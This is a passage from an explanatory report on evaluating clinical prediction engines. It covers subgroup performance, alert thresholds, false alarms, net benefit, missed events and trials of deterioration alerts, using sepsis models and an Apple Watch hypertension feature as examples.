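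Results for kidney injury are mixed too. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, studied six US health systems and concluded that a model is likely to perform worse at a new site because risk factors differ between populations. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, studied about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals and found that their model ranked patients similarly well inside and outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Cao's model had AUROCs ranging from 0.615 to 0.985 across VA hospitals. Chance probably explains some of that range, because the test set averaged fewer than 500 stays per hospital.

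Thresholds transfer even less well than rankings. In the four-system test of the second Epic model, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory, although each system had tuned the model to its own patients. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have received far more alerts if it had used Michigan's.

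A single hospital can contain similar differences. In the cohort with expert-confirmed sepsis, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Significance depends partly on each department's number of patients, so these percentages exaggerate or understate the medical difference by an unknown amount. Still, only lactate had a consistent link in all nine departments studied, which is a good reason to include care setting among the groups.

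### How many events a group needs

The Tufts test of the second Epic model shows that evidence quickly becomes scarce when researchers divide patients into groups. Tuttle and colleagues applied the same threshold to every patient and used one score per stay.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | 95% margin | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | ±13 points | 99% | 0.87 |
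| 34–69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | ±5 points | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | ±4 points | 68% | 0.75 |

The margins come from a standard approximation, where s is the sensitivity and n is the number of events:

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

For patients under 34, this gives 1.96 × √(0.352 × 0.648 / 54) = 0.127, or about 13 points either way. The 7,647 stays don't narrow this margin, because only patients with sepsis can show whether the engine catches sepsis. The 32-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is still too large to be chance. Its margin is also about 13 points, so the true gap is probably between 19 and 45.

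The engine makes different errors in different age groups. It missed 35 of the 54 young patients with sepsis but raised only about 60 false alarms among the young. Among patients over 69, it missed a third of the cases and raised about 2,300 false alarms. The AUROC is nevertheless highest for the young, because the engine ranks young patients well even though few of them reach the threshold.

Differences by race were much smaller. Sensitivity was 63% in white patients and 60% in Black patients, and Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar. But there were only 77 sepsis cases among Black patients, so the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, and the results are compatible with sensitivity in Black patients being anywhere from 15 points lower to 8 points higher. Estimating their sensitivity to within 5 points would take about 370 cases. The 77 cases came from two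 and a half months of data, so the hospitals would need about a year of data.

The four-system study also checked for performance gaps by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied mainly with each group's rate of sepsis, and no group stood out otherwise. But the study compared AUROCs and typical scores, not sensitivity at the alert threshold, so it could have missed a gap like the one between age groups at Tufts.

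A perfect score in a small group is especially suspect. *The silent trial*, which tested a model for patients with a swollen kidney, sensibly checked results by ultrasound machine and postal code as well as by sex. It reports a sensitivity of 100% for several groups, with a margin of 100% to 100%. Margins like these usually come from resampling the test patients, and resampling can't produce a missed case if the original sample has none. If a group has only ten events, an engine with a true sensitivity of 74% would catch all ten about one time in 20.

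### What the remedies can fix

Resampling means training the algorithm on some patients more often than others. Copying every woman's stay in the VA data ten times would give errors in women more weight during training. But the data would still contain only 94 distinct stays with severe injury, and a flexible model might memorise them. Developers must also split the patients into training and test sets before copying, or the same woman may end up in both.

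Some developers duplicate the records of patients who had the event to balance cases and non-cases, which inflates the predicted risks. At Tufts, 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. Raising that share to 50% multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.967 / 0.033, or about 29, so a patient with a true risk of 1% would get a prediction of about 23%. The developer has to divide the predicted odds by 29 before anyone uses them.

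Local tuning has better evidence, including the kidney model's results at Michigan. It needs enough local events, and it adapts the engine to local practices, including bad ones. If a hospital under-treats one group, an engine tuned on its records will predict less illness in that group. The kidney model also shows why developers should retest an updated engine on every outcome and at every hospital that will use it.

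Separate thresholds are the most direct remedy when an engine ranks patients in a group well by risk but rarely alerts on them. Tufts could lower the threshold for patients under 34 until the engine caught, say, 36 of the 54 cases instead of 19. This would cause more false alarms, and a threshold chosen from 54 cases might perform differently on the next 54, so the hospital should test it on new patients. Thresholds by ethnicity are harder to defend. In the four-system study, the category "other" included Native American, Middle Eastern and multiracial patients, and a single threshold is unlikely to suit them all.

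### Why equal errors and equal calibration conflict

When the predicted event is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect engine generally can't meet two common requirements for fairness at once. The first is that a given predicted risk means the same in every group. The second is that the engine misses the same share of cases and raises the same share of false alarms in every group.

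A hypothetical engine gives only two risks, 20% and 0.5%, and alerts on the higher one. Sepsis occurs in 0.7% of young patients and 7% of old ones, the same rates as at Tufts.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Given a 20% risk | 100, of whom 20 have sepsis | 3,335, of whom 667 have sepsis |
| Given a 0.5% risk | 9,900, of whom 50 have sepsis | 6,665, of whom 33 have sepsis |
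| Sensitivity | 29% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99% | 71% |

The engine is well calibrated for both young and old patients, since 20% of those with an alert have sepsis in each group. But it misses 71% of sepsis cases among the young and 5% among the old. The engine puts old patients in the high-risk category more often because more of them are at high risk.

Now suppose that the hospital sets separate thresholds so that sensitivity is 60% and specificity 90% in both groups. The positive predictive value then follows from the share of patients with sepsis, p:

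positive predictive value = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.1(1 − p))

The error rates are the same for young and old patients, but 4% of alerts on young patients turn out to be sepsis, compared with 31% of alerts on old patients.

A perfectly calibrated engine could produce an age gap similar to the one at Tufts, so the gap doesn't prove that the engine is faulty. Checking calibration within each age group would help to settle whether it is. Single-number summaries can hide which kind of fairness someone measured. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* reports an "equalized odds difference" of 0.08 between younger and older patients and a "demographic parity" score of 0.92 between men and women. The first compares error rates, while the second compares how often the model flags each group. A good demographic parity score therefore doesn't show that the model is equally accurate for men and women.

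The choice depends on how staff will use the output. If a doctor weighs the numerical risk against the harm of treatment, calibration matters most, because a 20% risk should lead to the same decision for any patient. If an alert only sends a nurse to take another set of readings, missing a case does much more harm than a wasted visit, so the argument for more equal sensitivity is stronger.

Once developers know the cause of a gap, they can choose a response.

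| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Too few events to judge the group | Collect more data, and state the margin of error until then |
| Good ranking, wrong risks | Recalibrate for that group or hospital |
| Good ranking and calibration, but too many missed cases | Consider a separate threshold, if staff can handle the extra alerts |
| Poor ranking, with enough local events | Retrain with local data, then retest every group |
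| Poor ranking, with too few events to retrain | Keep the engine off for that group and rely on the existing score and staff |
| Labels or sensors less accurate in the group | Correct them before retraining |

Turning an engine off for one group can also be dangerous if staff take the absence of an alert as a sign of low risk. The display should show that the engine isn't monitoring the patient instead of being left blank.

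## Setting alerts: false alarms and missed events

Once a hospital has decided which patients an engine will cover, it has to choose the score at which staff receive an alert. The results of the second Epic model at the University of Michigan show what is at stake. After exclusions, 4.1% of encounters there involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers chose, sensitivity was 60% and specificity 83%. In 10,000 such encounters, counting each patient once, that gives:

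| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| Not flagged | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Only 246 of the 1,876 flags, or 13%, are correct. With a specificity of 83%, the model wrongly flags 17% of patients without sepsis. There are 23 of these patients for every patient with sepsis, so the false alarms outnumber the correct flags. Michigan had 32,642 encounters in the four months of the study. At these rates, about 51 patients a day crossed the threshold, and about seven of them had sepsis.

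Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases of sepsis. The middle row of the next table comes from Michigan. The other two rows are estimates that assume the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
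| Lower | 80% | 64% | 328 | 82 | 3,452 | 9% |
| Michigan's | 60% | 83% | 246 | 164 | 1,630 | 13% |
| Higher | 40% | 93% | 164 | 246 | 671 | 20% |

As the alert threshold is lowered, each additional case found brings more false flags. Moving from the higher threshold to Michigan's finds 82 more cases, with 12 false flags for each. Moving from Michigan's to the lower one finds another 82, with 22 false flags for each.

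The share of patients who develop the illness matters as much as the alert threshold. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a model would produce 60 correct flags and 1,683 false ones on a ward where 1% of patients develop sepsis. About 3% of its flags would be correct, compared with 28% on a ward where 10% of patients develop it.

### How frequent scoring adds false alarms

Epic's engine produces a score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and each one is another chance to cross the threshold by accident. The median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Suppose that each score had a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one during the stay would be:

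1 − 0.998⁹³ = 17%

That is Michigan's actual false-flag rate per encounter. The chance of a false flag would be 4% for a patient with 19 scores and 45% for one with 299. A quarter of Michigan's patients had 19 scores or fewer, and a quarter had 299 or more.

High scores cluster in the same patients, who stay above the threshold for hours, so staff see many repeated warnings about a few people. When the researchers judged every score separately, about 4% of the scores not followed by sepsis within four hours were above the threshold. If these had occurred at random, 98% of stays would have included a false alarm. The true figure is much lower because of the clustering.

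*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a workload of 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The range is 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counts.

Counting flagged patients instead of alerts hides much of this. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, tested a boosted-tree engine for a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. It predicts resuscitation, emergency doses of adrenaline, unplanned breathing tubes and connection to a heart-lung machine. They replayed two years of admissions with a score every hour and a 12-hour silence after each alert. Here are three ways of counting at a threshold that catches 80% of events:

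| Method | Flags or alerts per true one |
|---|---|
| One chosen moment per admission, two hours before the event | 1.6 |
| Hourly replay, each admission counted once | 9.3 |
| Hourly replay, every alert counted | about 30 |

The published rate of 0.20 alerts per patient-day over 60,251 patient-days gives an estimated total of about 12,000 alerts, for some 400 events caught. That may still be a workable load, because a 100-bed unit would get ten alerts per 12-hour shift, with a median warning time of ten hours before the event.

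The choice of count also affects comparisons. At equal sensitivity, the unit's older rule-based tool flagged 9.4 admissions for every true one and the new engine flagged 6.0, a reduction of about a third. Alerts per patient-day fell by about 70%, from 0.10 to 0.03. Mehta and colleagues recommend alerts per patient-day for this reason, and a charge nurse can use that figure to plan a shift.

### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each error

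A hospital can't choose between the three thresholds without deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose it is r times worse. For a patient with risk p, staying silent has an expected cost of p × r, and alerting has an expected cost of 1 − p. The hospital should alert when the first is larger, which happens when:

p > 1 / (1 + r)

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer. If missing it is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, doctors should operate only when the risk of cancer is above 1 / (4 + 1) = 20%. If missing sepsis is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary bedside check, doctors should check patients whose risk is above 5%.

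Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to judge a whole set of alerts. Vickers and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of patients and pₜ the threshold risk. At 5%, the last fraction is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. For Michigan:

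246 / 10,000 − (1,630 / 10,000) × 1/19 = 0.0246 − 0.0086 = 0.016

The false alarms offset the benefit of 86 of the 246 cases found, so the net benefit equals that of finding 160 cases per 10,000 encounters with no false alarms.

An engine also has to do better than both alerting on everyone and alerting on nobody. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines a model's clinical utility as its net benefit minus that of the better of these two policies, and calls the model clinically harmful if the difference is negative at one or more thresholds. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 encounters for the thresholds above.

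| Policy | Miss 49 times worse (2%) | Miss 19 times worse (5%) | Miss 9 times worse (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | **258** | 146 | −56 |
| Michigan's threshold | 213 | **160** | 65 |
| Higher threshold | 150 | 129 | **89** |
| Alert on everyone | 214 | −95 | −656 |
| Alert on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three thresholds is the best choice for one of the assumed ratios of harm between a miss and a false alarm. If a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm, using any of the three would be worse than using no engine.

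The number of false alarms worth accepting for each real case depends on what staff do after an alert. Repeating a set of vital signs takes a nurse a few minutes, so 19 unnecessary checks may be acceptable for each case found. Giving powerful antibiotics to 19 people who don't need them is much harder to justify. A hospital that uses the same alert threshold for both actions will have the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

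*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures and recommends a few for every study. One of these is net benefit, plotted as a decision curve over a range of threshold risks. The curve requires calibrated probabilities, so a hospital would have to recalibrate Epic's scores before plotting one.

Net benefit also has limitations. It gives a correct flag the same weight whether or not the doctor has already started treatment. It also weights every false alarm in a shift equally, although the fiftieth may do more harm than the first by leading staff to ignore the rest.

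### Evidence on alarm fatigue

Staff who receive too many false alarms may respond late, switch alarms off or stop believing them, a problem known as "alarm fatigue". Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms from bedside monitors, which sound when a reading crosses a fixed limit, were false. In one hospital analysis, alarms averaged 350 per patient per day, or about one every four minutes, and fewer than 7% of them related to a real change in the patient.

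Risk engines alert far less often than that, so the figures don't carry over directly. But a nurse can check a loose wire at a glance, while an alert about possible sepsis means reading the record and examining the patient. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* says that false alerts from sepsis engines often lead to alarm fatigue, burnout and mistrust. The engine at Tufts produced 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues think staff could not sustain that workload, but the engine ran in silent mode, so no nurse experienced it.

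Making an engine more sensitive can lead staff to act on fewer sepsis cases if the extra alerts tire them. Suppose staff act on 90% of alerts at Michigan's threshold but only 60% at the lower one, which produces twice as many. They would then act on 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of sepsis cases at the first setting and 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% at the second. These response rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own by logging how soon someone opens each alert and examines the patient, then comparing busy weeks with quiet ones.

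### Ways to send fewer alerts

Every method of cutting alerts can also hide a real event.

| Method | How it cuts alerts | How it can cause a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing | Blocks repeats for some hours | The patient gets worse during the silence |
| Persistence | Waits for several high scores | The alert comes later |
| Human review | A nurse or doctor screens the flags | The reviewer dismisses a real case |
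| Tiers | Reserves urgent alerts for the highest risks | Staff neglect the lower tier |
| Abstention | Gives no risk for unfamiliar data | Staff take no answer to mean low risk |

**Silencing** reduces the number of alerts because high scores come in runs. A patient who stays above the threshold for eight hours has 32 scores above it, and an eight-hour silence turns these into one alert. At all four health systems that tested the second Epic model, alerts were most frequent just after admission, and a simulated eight-hour silence cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

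The silence can also block a later, better-timed alert, which Tuttle and colleagues suspected had happened at Tufts. A safer rule would end the silence early if the patient's score rose by a set amount. ICUGuardian's alert control has a similar exception for problems that get worse.

Persistence rules, which trigger an alert only after several high scores in a row, suit slow conditions better than fast ones. Requiring four high scores would prevent alerts from brief spikes, such as one caused by a mistyped temperature. With a score every 15 minutes, it would also delay each alert by 45 minutes. At Emory, the median warning before sepsis was only 1.9 hours, so the delay would use up about 40% of it. The rule would prevent few false alarms among patients whose scores stay high for hours.

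In **human review**, a person checks the engine's flags before they reach the doctors. The four-system study suggests team huddles or a quick screen by the bedside nurse. Reviewing Michigan's 51 flagged patients a day would take more than four hours at five minutes each. Suppose the reviewer passes on 80% of the real cases and dismisses 70% of the false ones. Of 10,000 encounters, 197 correct flags and 489 false ones would reach the doctors, so 29% of the flags would be correct instead of 13%. But sensitivity would fall from 60% to 48%, because the reviewer would dismiss some real cases. Net benefit at a 5% threshold risk would rise slightly, from 0.016 to 0.017, before counting the reviewer's time.

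Tiered alerts match the action to the patient's risk. The three thresholds in the earlier table could trigger an urgent visit, an extra set of vital signs and placement on a watch list.

| Tier | Patients per 10,000 | With sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent visit | 835 | 164 | 20% |
| Extra vital signs | 1,041 | 82 | 8% |
| Watch list | 1,904 | 82 | 4% |

Patients in the bottom tier have almost exactly the hospital's average risk, so listing them gives staff no useful information. The combined event rate for everyone above the lowest threshold (9%) hides this, so a hospital should calculate the rate for each tier separately.

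### COMPOSER and the option of giving no answer

An engine can also withhold a prediction when a patient's data look unlike anything in its training set. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego that does this. It predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead in emergency departments and intensive care.

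COMPOSER takes 34 vital signs and blood tests, their recent trends and six background facts, and updates hourly. First it reduces the influence of old measurements. With δ for the hours since a measurement and α for a number learned separately for each input, the weight is:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(α²δ/24))

A fresh value has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.83 after 8 hours and 0.54 after 24 hours. The inputs are on a scale where the average is 0, so a smaller weight moves an old result towards average. The weighting is meant to account for a value's age without letting the network learn that staff measure sick patients more often. The drawback is that an abnormal result gradually counts for less if nobody repeats the test.

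A second network then compresses the inputs into a short list of numbers. COMPOSER compares this list with two reference sets from past patients, one of hours before sepsis and one of hours without it. For each set it calculates:

p = share of the set's examples that are at least as unusual as the new one

An example is "unusual" if it has little in common with the others in its set. Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples, and only 30 in the sepsis set and 10 in the other are as unusual as the new patient. The two values are then 0.03 and 0.01. COMPOSER predicts only if at least one value is above the cut-off of 0.05, so it labels this hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk. This method, a form of conformal prediction, checks only whether the patient's data resemble the examples in the sets, so a patient whose data do resemble them can still get a wrong prediction.

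The test used 515,720 patients at San Diego and Emory. In intensive care, COMPOSER abstained on 25% to 28% of the hours without sepsis and 12% to 14% of the hours before sepsis. In emergency departments, it abstained on 14% to 16% and 7% to 10% of these hours, respectively. Across the six patient groups, it abstained for the whole period before sepsis in a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

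Shashikumar and colleagues report 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than the comparison models.

| Setting | Comparison | False alarms per patient-hour, comparison | COMPOSER | Positive predictive value, comparison | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, intensive care | Plain neural network | 0.296 | 0.043 | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Emory, emergency | Plain neural network | 0.172 | 0.038 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
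| San Diego, intensive care | Epic's sepsis alert | 0.132 | 0.029 | 31.2% | 35.5% |
| San Diego, emergency | Epic's sepsis alert | 0.050 | 0.047 | 35.9% | 20.8% |

In a 20-bed unit, the first row would mean 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. That comparison seems to overstate COMPOSER's advantage. The test silenced COMPOSER for six hours after each alarm, which limits it to roughly 0.17 alarms per patient-hour. The plain network's rate of 0.296 is well above that limit, so its alarms were probably counted without the six-hour silence. Specificity rose from 67.0% to 90.7%, which implies a smaller drop of 72% in the share of sepsis-free hours with a false alarm. Even that drop is hard to reconcile with a positive predictive value that barely changed. COMPOSER also weights old measurements differently from the plain network, so the improvement can't all be attributed to abstention.

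The last row is less favorable to COMPOSER, which raised about as many false alarms in San Diego's emergency department as the Epic alert then in use. COMPOSER did catch more, though. The published figures imply that Epic's alert was on for about 52% of the hours before sepsis, compared with 80% for COMPOSER's.

About half of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients who met at least one of six other conditions within 72 hours. These included a suspected infection without organ failure, a need for a ventilator, and sepsis that began more than 48 hours later. Such alarms may have been worth a visit. But some of the conditions are broad, such as being "at risk" of kidney injury, and the share is hard to interpret without the same figure for patients who had no alarm.

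Staff still have no settled procedure for handling an indeterminate result. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating these cases by score and by how much data is missing, so that staff could order new blood tests for a patient with few results. They also say they did not optimise COMPOSER for ordinary wards, where nurses measure patients less often. It might therefore abstain much more often on Mrs Lind's ward.

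A later version adds a language model that reads the clinical notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes using it only when COMPOSER's score is close to the threshold, which costs less than running it for every patient. The language model reduces false alarms by looking for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. It doesn't review patients whose scores are far below the threshold, so it can't catch any sepsis cases among them.

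### Filtering alarms from bedside monitors

Unlike false risk alerts, false monitor alarms often occur because a sensor has slipped or the patient has moved, which the signal may show. Ramachandran's SigmaMedStat, a neural network, is designed to distinguish real heart-rhythm alarms from false ones using the 60 seconds before each alarm. It splits the minute into six parts and turns the heart tracings, pulse signal and breathing signal in each part into images. A network that processes sequences then looks for gradual changes in rhythm rather than sudden artefacts.

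The test used 498 recordings, 158 of them real alarms. The AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.641 for a network that treated the minute as a single picture. Most of that gap may come from something other than splitting the minute into six parts. In a separate test that changed only the number of parts, the network scored 0.778 with one part and 0.811 with six.

| | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
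| Kept | 93 | 52 |
| Screened out | 65 | 288 |

The filter removes 85% of the false alarms and 41% of the real ones. Some of the real alarms warn of a stopped heart, the type the filter handled worst. Lowering its threshold would keep some of the real alarms, but the filter assigned a confidence above 80% to 85 of its 117 errors, so a small change wouldn't be enough. Ramachandran concludes that the filter isn't good enough to work alone. One earlier system, which used five minutes of signal instead of one, reached a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 92%.

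A hospital could use a filter of this quality to rank alarms instead of silencing them. Staff would still hear the alarms that the filter classifies as false, but with a less urgent sound.

### Why engines miss events

The simplest cause of a miss is a high threshold, which accounts for the 164 unflagged cases at Michigan. Lowering the threshold helps only if the patient's score was reasonably close to it.

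Other alerts arrive too late. At Tufts the engine flagged 650 of 1,049 sepsis cases in advance, with a median warning of two hours. A quarter of those warnings came 45 minutes or less before onset. Mrs Lind waited 45 minutes between her doctor's antibiotic order and the first dose, so with the same delay, a warning that short would have left no time to begin treatment before onset. Tuttle and colleagues report that the other 399 cases had a score above the threshold at the time of onset. Those alerts would also be late, but a hospital that counted only whether an alert ever fired would record them as successes.

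When measurements are missing, a model can miss cases that changing the alert threshold would not catch. For example, Epic advises hospitals to discard its second model's first-hour scores if there is no blood count yet. The four-system study excluded the sepsis cases affected by this advice. The table extends the earlier estimate for Michigan to all four systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
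|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity as published | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity with excluded cases counted as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The share of patients excluded depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood, so a slow laboratory leaves more patients unmonitored. COMPOSER has a similar gap. Its predictions started two hours into an emergency visit and four hours into intensive care, and the test left out anyone who already had sepsis.

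Later in a hospital stay, filled-in values can hide the same problem. If nobody has checked a patient since morning, the model still uses her morning readings, even if she has become sicker since then.

### Weak responses to extreme values

An engine's risk estimate can also barely change when a patient's readings become dangerous. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, using models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. They took the records of a few real patients who had survived with healthy readings, changed one or more vital signs to critical levels and ran the models again. The team expected the models to give all 177,507 of these artificial cases a high risk.

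| Model | One vital sign critical, share recognised | Several critical |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM (a network that reads the hours in order) | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| LSTM with a separate channel for each measurement | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Overall, the models missed 66% of the injuries in these artificial cases. The third model gave patients with a body temperature below 34 °C a risk of 1% to 8%, well under its alert threshold of 22%. In a test of consciousness, it gave several patients with severe brain impairment a risk close to zero.

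Logistic regression gives breathing rate a single weight, so if fast breathing raises the predicted risk, slow breathing must lower it, even though both extremes are dangerous. Neural networks can learn a U-shaped risk curve. A transformer learned one for blood pressure but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Pias and colleagues also tried giving deaths more weight in training and adding artificial examples of them, but neither reliably helped. They think the main reason is that the training data contain few extreme readings.

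The 66% miss rate applies to artificial cases, not real patients. Doctors reviewed only 18 of these cases, and the team labelled the rest as deaths because the readings were in a critical range. Someone with one abnormal reading and everything else normal for 48 hours may well survive, and some combinations of readings may never occur. The test is more convincing as a check that predicted risk moves in the right direction. Risk should rise as breathing slows from 16 to 6 breaths a minute, whatever the exact chance of death.

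Developers can test how an engine handles extreme breathing rates by copying one patient's row, changing the rate one step at a time from 4 to 50 breaths a minute, and plotting the predicted risk. If the risk doesn't rise toward both extremes, the hospital can keep a fixed rule alongside the engine, such as calling the emergency team whenever a patient's NEWS2 score is 7 or more. The rule will add some false alarms, but it doesn't depend on how many patients with extreme breathing rates were in the training data.

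### False reassurance from a watch

When a home monitor misses an event, the user often gets no sign of it. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns of possible high blood pressure (hypertension) without measuring blood pressure. The watch records a minute of the optical pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer is sitting still (Apple, 2025). A model scores each recording, and the watch sends a notification if the average score over 30 days is above a threshold. This is an extreme form of persistence rule, and it suits a condition that lasts for years.

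Apple set the threshold to keep false alarms rare. In its validation study, 1,863 people without a previous diagnosis wore the watch and took their own blood pressure with an arm cuff twice a day for a month.

| Group by cuff readings | People | Notified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 4.7% |
| Elevated, below hypertension | 308 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 281 | 53.7% |

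The overall sensitivity was 41.2% and the specificity 92.3%. Nearly half of the people with the more serious stage 2 got no notification.

The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) reports an analysis in the medical journal JAMA that applied Apple's figures to US adults unaware of any blood-pressure problem.

| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After a notification | After none |
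|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

Among 1,000 people aged 60 or over, 450 have hypertension. The watch notifies 185 of them, along with 42 people who don't have it. Of the 773 people it doesn't notify, 265 (34%) have hypertension. A notification is more reliable in this age group than in any other, but not getting one is also less reassuring. Across all ages, MedTech Dive reports that 69% of people who are notified have hypertension and 79% of those who aren't notified don't have it.

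These estimates match a calculation that uses the same sensitivity and specificity for everybody. Apple found higher sensitivity and lower specificity in older people, so for them getting no notification is probably a little more reassuring than the table suggests, and getting one is probably a little less reliable. Apple's study covered a single 30-day period. Someone who wears the watch for a year gets about 12 assessments, which should catch more cases and produce more false notifications.

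The watch could cause harm if a person skips a cuff measurement because it hasn't sent an alert. The University of Pennsylvania, where the lead author works, warns of this false confidence, and Apple tells users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. The analysis calculated probabilities and didn't measure whether people skip their checks. US guidelines recommend screening with a cuff every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors, and the absence of an alert is no reason to change that schedule.

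### Auditing missed events

A hospital cannot find the events its system missed by reviewing only alerts, so the audit has to start with every death, cardiac arrest, unplanned move to intensive care and confirmed case of sepsis over a period such as the past month. For each event, reviewers replay the scores and alerts as staff saw them, then work through a series of questions and stop at the first one answered "no".

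| Question | If not, look for | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did the engine score the patient before the event? | A failed data feed, the first hour, an excluded group | Show "not monitored" and rely on NEWS2 |
| Were the main measurements present and recent? | Old or filled-in values | Prompt staff to measure again |
| Did a score cross the threshold? | A near miss, or a flat response to extreme values | Change the threshold, or add a fixed rule |
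| Did the alert reach someone? | Silencing, abstention, the wrong recipient | Let a rising score end the silence |
| Was there time to act? | A crossing just before the event | Shorten delays in results, or retrain for a longer horizon |
| Did staff act? | Fatigue, workload, a reasonable decision to wait | Review the alert load and the response |

Suppose the engine on Mrs Lind's ward alerts at a risk of 10% and then stays silent for eight hours. At 12:00 it put her risk at 11%. The nurse examined her, found a mild fever and moved on. At 17:00 the risk was 18%, but nobody saw it. An ordinary performance report would count her as a success because the engine flagged her hours before her sepsis. In the audit, the answer to the second question is "no" because her last creatinine result was eight hours old, and reviewers who read on find another "no" at the fourth. For her, letting the rise from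 11% to 18% end the silence would be the more useful repair.

The list of events also leaves out untreated sepsis, because most labels miss it. Reviewers therefore need to read some records of patients with no alert and no sepsis label. Random sampling is slow. At Michigan's rates, 300 unflagged records would contain about six cases of sepsis. If reviewers find none in 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. They will find more cases by starting with unexpected deaths and patients who came back within days, but they also need the random sample to estimate how many cases the hospital is missing.

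## Finding out whether alerts help patients

An audit can show that an engine flags most patients before they collapse, but not that any of them do better as a result. Suppose ten of every 1,000 patients on a ward would die without the engine. The number it could save shrinks at each step from flagging to treatment.

| Step | Share | Deaths that remain preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Engine flags the patient in time | 60% | 6.0 |
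| Staff had not already recognised the problem | 50% | 3.0 |
| Someone acts on the alert | 70% | 2.1 |
| Treatment saves the patient | 20% | 0.42 |

The engine would prevent 0.42 deaths per 1,000 patients, or about 4% of the deaths among them. Raising its sensitivity from 60% to 70% would prevent another 0.07 deaths per 1,000, and getting staff to act on every alert would prevent another 0.18.

### Why a correct alert may change nothing

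An alert about Mrs Lind at 18:30 would have come four and a half hours before her move to intensive care, but ten minutes after her doctor ordered antibiotics. An alert at 14:30 could have helped if it had reached someone able to examine her and order tests. Some patients, though, have no effective treatment left, however early the alert comes.

*A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* tested alerts on eight general wards of a US academic hospital between 2007 and 2011. It used a randomised crossover design, in which wards switch between having alerts and not having them. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* reports that the trial included 19,116 patients and that the alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. But flagged patients died or moved to intensive care equally often whether or not the hospital sent the alerts. The alerts went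 to the nurse manager, who then had to get somebody else to act.

*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested whether it helped to send alerts to a rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who come to the ward. The trial included 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. With alerts, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without. A trial of this size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on that difference, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

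### What each study design leaves uncertain

| Design | Comparison | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same wards in an earlier period | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Staggered rollout | Hospitals with the engine and hospitals still waiting | The order of the rollout, and trends over time |
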